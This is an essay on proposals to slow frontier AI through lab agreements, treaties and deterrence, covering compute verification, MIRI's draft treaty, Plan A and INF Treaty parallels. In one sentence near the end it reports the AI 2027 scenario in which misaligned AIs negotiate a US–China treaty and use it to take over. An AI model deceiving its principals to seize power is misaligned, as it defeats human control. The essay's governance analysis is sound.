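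Enikos also reports that few people know what form the compact will take and that Burnham will need American and Chinese approval. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his position with Trump's dismissal of international guardrails. One person familiar with the British discussions suggested starting with something close to a coalition of the willing. Its members would have some influence, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory those chips need. But it is hard to imagine these countries withholding supplies from the United States to slow it down.

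### Racing only if the other side races

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in a 2026 essay that a deal between countries may be easier than people assume. He thinks AI could be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a catastrophe would be so bad for everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt, each side races only if it expects the other to race.

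In Carlsmith's example, if your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If both go slowly, the chance of extinction is 10%, and otherwise the world order falls somewhere between your country leading and the rival leading.

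Suppose, for example, that your government values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, and a world its rival leads at 0.2. It values a world where both went slowly at 0.6, halfway between the last two. Suppose also that if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You go slowly** | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| **You race** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.29 |

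A government does best by matching its rival's pace. If the rival goes slowly, for example, going slowly is worth 0.54 and racing 0.50. Both sides going slowly and both sides racing are stable outcomes, so a government's expectations about its rival can decide which one happens. An administration that announces that China will never slow down makes it more likely that China will keep racing.

The result depends on what officials believe. With the same risks, a government would race even against a slow rival if it valued a world led by that rival at less than about 0.11, hardly better than extinction. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead suggests a value close to that. Officials who put the risk from racing at only 5% would also race whatever the other side did. Carlsmith concedes that such a player might not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

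Carlsmith is more optimistic about rules within a country than between countries, because national governments already regulate companies and no equivalent authority exists above them. Carlsmith isn't sure there should be one, since a body strong enough to restrain every country could abuse its power. A deal might also give authoritarian governments an advantage, or hold back AI progress that later arrived all at once. Carlsmith still wants governments to build the means to slow down in case the evidence of danger gets stronger. This is more practical for frontier AI than for most software, because frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a narrow supply chain.

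### A managed delay, a halt and a threat

The most detailed plan for a deal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote at its launch that, in the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted, and their plan delays it by ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan.

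Under Plan A, countries would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up to the frontier. This is partly an answer to Carlsmith's worry about power, since no company or state would be far ahead. Each side would also deliberately leave its computing facilities open to destruction by the other, so that neither could gain much by breaking the deal and racing. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

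Publishing everything would make enforcement harder, because a secret project could use the world's best methods and would need fewer chips to catch up. Buteau notes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the plan assumes the most dangerous progress needs large data centres and scarce, advanced chips. If a small team found a way to build superintelligence without them, the joint regulators might never notice. Semafor objects on political grounds, comparing the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside greed and self-interest.

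The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a stricter agreement. Its May 2025 research agenda favoured building an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then using it for an international halt. That November its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor those above 10^22. It would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer.

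MIRI acknowledges in its draft that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but it considers all this better than a race. A government would accept these terms only if it agreed with MIRI about the danger, whereas it could support Amodei's rules or the Manchester Compact even if it were much less worried.

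In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no signed agreement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that countries will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI, and that each will hold back because it expects this. The sabotage could start with spies tampering with a training run, move on to cyberattacks on power and cooling, and end with missile strikes on data centres. Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, joined Meta three months later to lead its work on superintelligence.

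| Proposal | What countries could not do | How rivals would check | What would happen to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Build superintelligence before 2040 or keep AI research secret | Joint regulators monitor data centres and read the research | Rivals could destroy its compute |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Train above 10^24 operations or do banned research | Inspectors track chips and check how people use them | Sanctions, and force as a last resort |
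| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Make a bid for dominance | Spying | Sabotage |

Deterrence works only if a country can tell when its rival has gone too far. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but an AI project that is speeding itself up may look from outside like a data centre doing its usual work. Even well-informed researchers underestimated how much Anthropic had sped up this year. A country might act too late if it waited for proof, but without proof it might bomb a nuclear power over an ordinary AI project. The threat of attack also would not slow ordinary progress, since both countries could keep improving their models as long as neither seemed about to win.

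### What inspectors could count

Chips are the easiest thing to track. A few companies design the most advanced ones, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and every factory that makes them depends on ASML's machines. Inspectors could record each chip when it left the factory and later visit the data centre to confirm that it was still there. But millions of chips are already in use without such records, and smugglers have moved many of them.

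Large data centres are also hard to hide. A site that uses a gigawatt needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and it gives off heat they can detect. But a country would not need a site that large to cheat. A hidden cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would complete 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months. It would use around 14 megawatts, including cooling, which is about as much as 11,000 American homes and less than many ordinary factories. Kaplan says most of this year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a cluster this size could train something close to today's frontier if its owners knew the methods.

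MIRI's draft requires countries to declare and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to complete 10^24 operations. The rule would make it hard to hide a training run, but inspectors would have to keep track of equipment small enough to fit in a cupboard.

Governments would also need to know what declared chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. Inspectors could later check a lab's account of how it trained the model against these snapshots. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, since a large pretraining run moves much more data between them than serving customers does. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because a model spends much of it generating answers, just as it does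 for customers.

Algorithms are the hardest part of an agreement to verify, because a researcher can memorize a better training method and take it elsewhere without satellites detecting anything. Better methods would also steadily weaken a training limit of 10^24 operations unless countries kept lowering it or restricted research. Governments would have to enforce a ban on research through interviews, whistleblowers and spying, which are less reliable than counting chips.

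Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to pay for better verification technology now, even though they are unsure whether slowing down is worth the downsides. They also want to extend the American lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. Better verification would help a deal under almost any assumptions, but extending the lead could give Beijing another reason to suspect that talk of safety is a cover for containment.

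### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspections. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years, and they destroyed 2,692 missiles.

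Inspectors first visited missile sites to confirm how many missiles each side had, then watched the missiles being destroyed. After that, each country could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Once inspectors named a site, the host had nine hours to get them there. Each side also kept inspectors around the clock outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans could X-ray large containers, because the factory made a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one.

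Evaluators with desks inside Anthropic and OpenAI resemble the American inspectors stationed at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk under the INF Treaty. But that treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding even one would prove cheating, while banned and permitted AI work can run on the same chips within the same hour. The missiles also had no civilian use, and people's savings didn't depend on them, whereas AI inspectors would be asking to look inside a country's most valuable industry. Even destroying every machine a model was trained on might not eliminate it, because a copy could survive elsewhere.

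Another difference is the time available. The negotiations began in November 1981 and took six years. If the American and Chinese dialogue that started this autumn took as long to produce a treaty, it would finish in late 2032. In *AI 2040*, without an agreement, superintelligence would arrive two years before that.

The way the treaty ended is also less encouraging. Inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to the United States, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014 and withdrew in August 2019. Russia denied cheating throughout. A treaty on AI could not survive a five-year dispute over whether one side had broken it, because the side that cheated might have won the AI race by then.

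### Labs and governments side by side

Rivals in a repeated game keep an agreement only if they can catch cheating quickly and punish it hard enough. Labs would probably be better at catching it quickly, and governments at punishing it.

| | Agreement among labs | Agreement among governments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | At least five American labs, plus several Chinese ones | Two matter most, but countries that host data centres would also have to cooperate |
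| Detection time | Days with embedded evaluators, months if rivals wait for published reports | Probably weeks for a large new site; perhaps years for a hidden cluster or secret research |
| Power to punish | Resume racing, cancel contracts or tell the public | Sanctions, chip controls, tariffs or sabotage |
| Legal authority | Each lab controls its own models, but a joint limit may break antitrust law | Can bind every company at home once a law or treaty is in force |
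| Staying power | As long as executives and investors want it | Could last decades, but a new leader may withdraw |
| Reach over outsiders | None | All domestic labs, and foreign ones to some extent through the supply of chips |

Labs would arguably find it easier than governments to agree. Their leaders have endorsed a slower pace, their researchers understand one another's work, and METR has people inside two of them. Altman or Amodei can stop a training run within hours. An American treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to support it even if all 56 Democrats did. A president could instead sign an agreement that doesn't need the Senate, but the next president could drop it just as easily. An OpenAI employee also seems far more likely to accept an evaluator who works for Anthropic too than a Chinese official is to accept an American one.

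Governments can deal with outsiders better than labs can. A deal among labs lasts only until someone who didn't sign catches up, and the labs can't stop that. A government can forbid domestic companies to race, whether or not their executives agree. Governments can also trade concessions on one issue for gains on another, while a lab that is losing a race can offer its rivals little except a promise to stop. At their summit in September, Trump and Xi dealt with tariffs, coal and AI within a few days, so a government that lost something on AI could make up for it elsewhere.

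For now, labs are better placed than governments to agree on a slowdown, because agreement requires a shared belief that the danger is real. Several lab leaders believe it is, but Trump does not. A change of mind in Washington would improve governments' chances more than better inspection technology would, and it could happen much faster than the INF negotiations did. But an agreement among labs would probably produce only a short slowdown, since Google or Meta might not join and Chinese labs would keep going.

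### A lab agreement with one government behind it

American labs might also agree on a limit with their own government's help. In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, John Strand, who runs a cybersecurity company, said he could not see restrictions working unless governments and labs moved in the same direction.

The White House accord is the closest thing to a test of whether a government can get labs to agree when they haven't done so themselves. Seventeen days after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, the administration had persuaded six companies to accept common internal controls and outside auditors. They included Musk's companies and Meta, which had been reluctant to let outsiders test its models. The labs had not managed this on their own in three years of the Frontier Model Forum. So even without passing a law, a government can bring in companies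 that would otherwise stay out.

The accord does not cover the pace of scaling, however, because the government behind it does not want scaling to slow. Even if it did, encouragement alone would probably not be enough, because a supportive letter from the Justice Department could not stop customers from suing the labs over a joint limit on output. An act of Congress could block such suits. A single state might also be able to, since antitrust law lets a state authorise agreements between competitors if it clearly intends to restrict competition and actively supervises the result. The Trump administration would almost certainly fight a state that tried.

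If the government were willing, this arrangement would let the labs work out limits they understood, officials impose them on any company that refused, and evaluators already inside the labs check compliance. It would not need China's consent at the start, but it would last only as long as the American lead allowed, unless China responded with limits of its own.

Rival governments can show mutual restraint without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither side could properly check the other's promises, but each thought the weapons had become more of a risk than an asset. A visible and well-checked American limit on AI scaling might give Beijing reason to believe the United States was serious, but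 China would also have to think that slowing down was worth giving up a chance to catch up.

### When a treaty might come

Few forecasts give a date for a treaty, and most of those that do are scenarios. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China reach a deal in July 2028. In the race ending, they reach one in 2029, but the AIs that negotiate it are misaligned and use it to take over. *AI 2027* includes both endings to show what might follow from a decision made in 2027, so neither is a prediction that a treaty is likely.

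Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt Plan A, according to Lawfare. Burnham's November 2027 target is for a political compact that may contain no binding limits.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami this month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, and they have not settled their dispute over AI chips.
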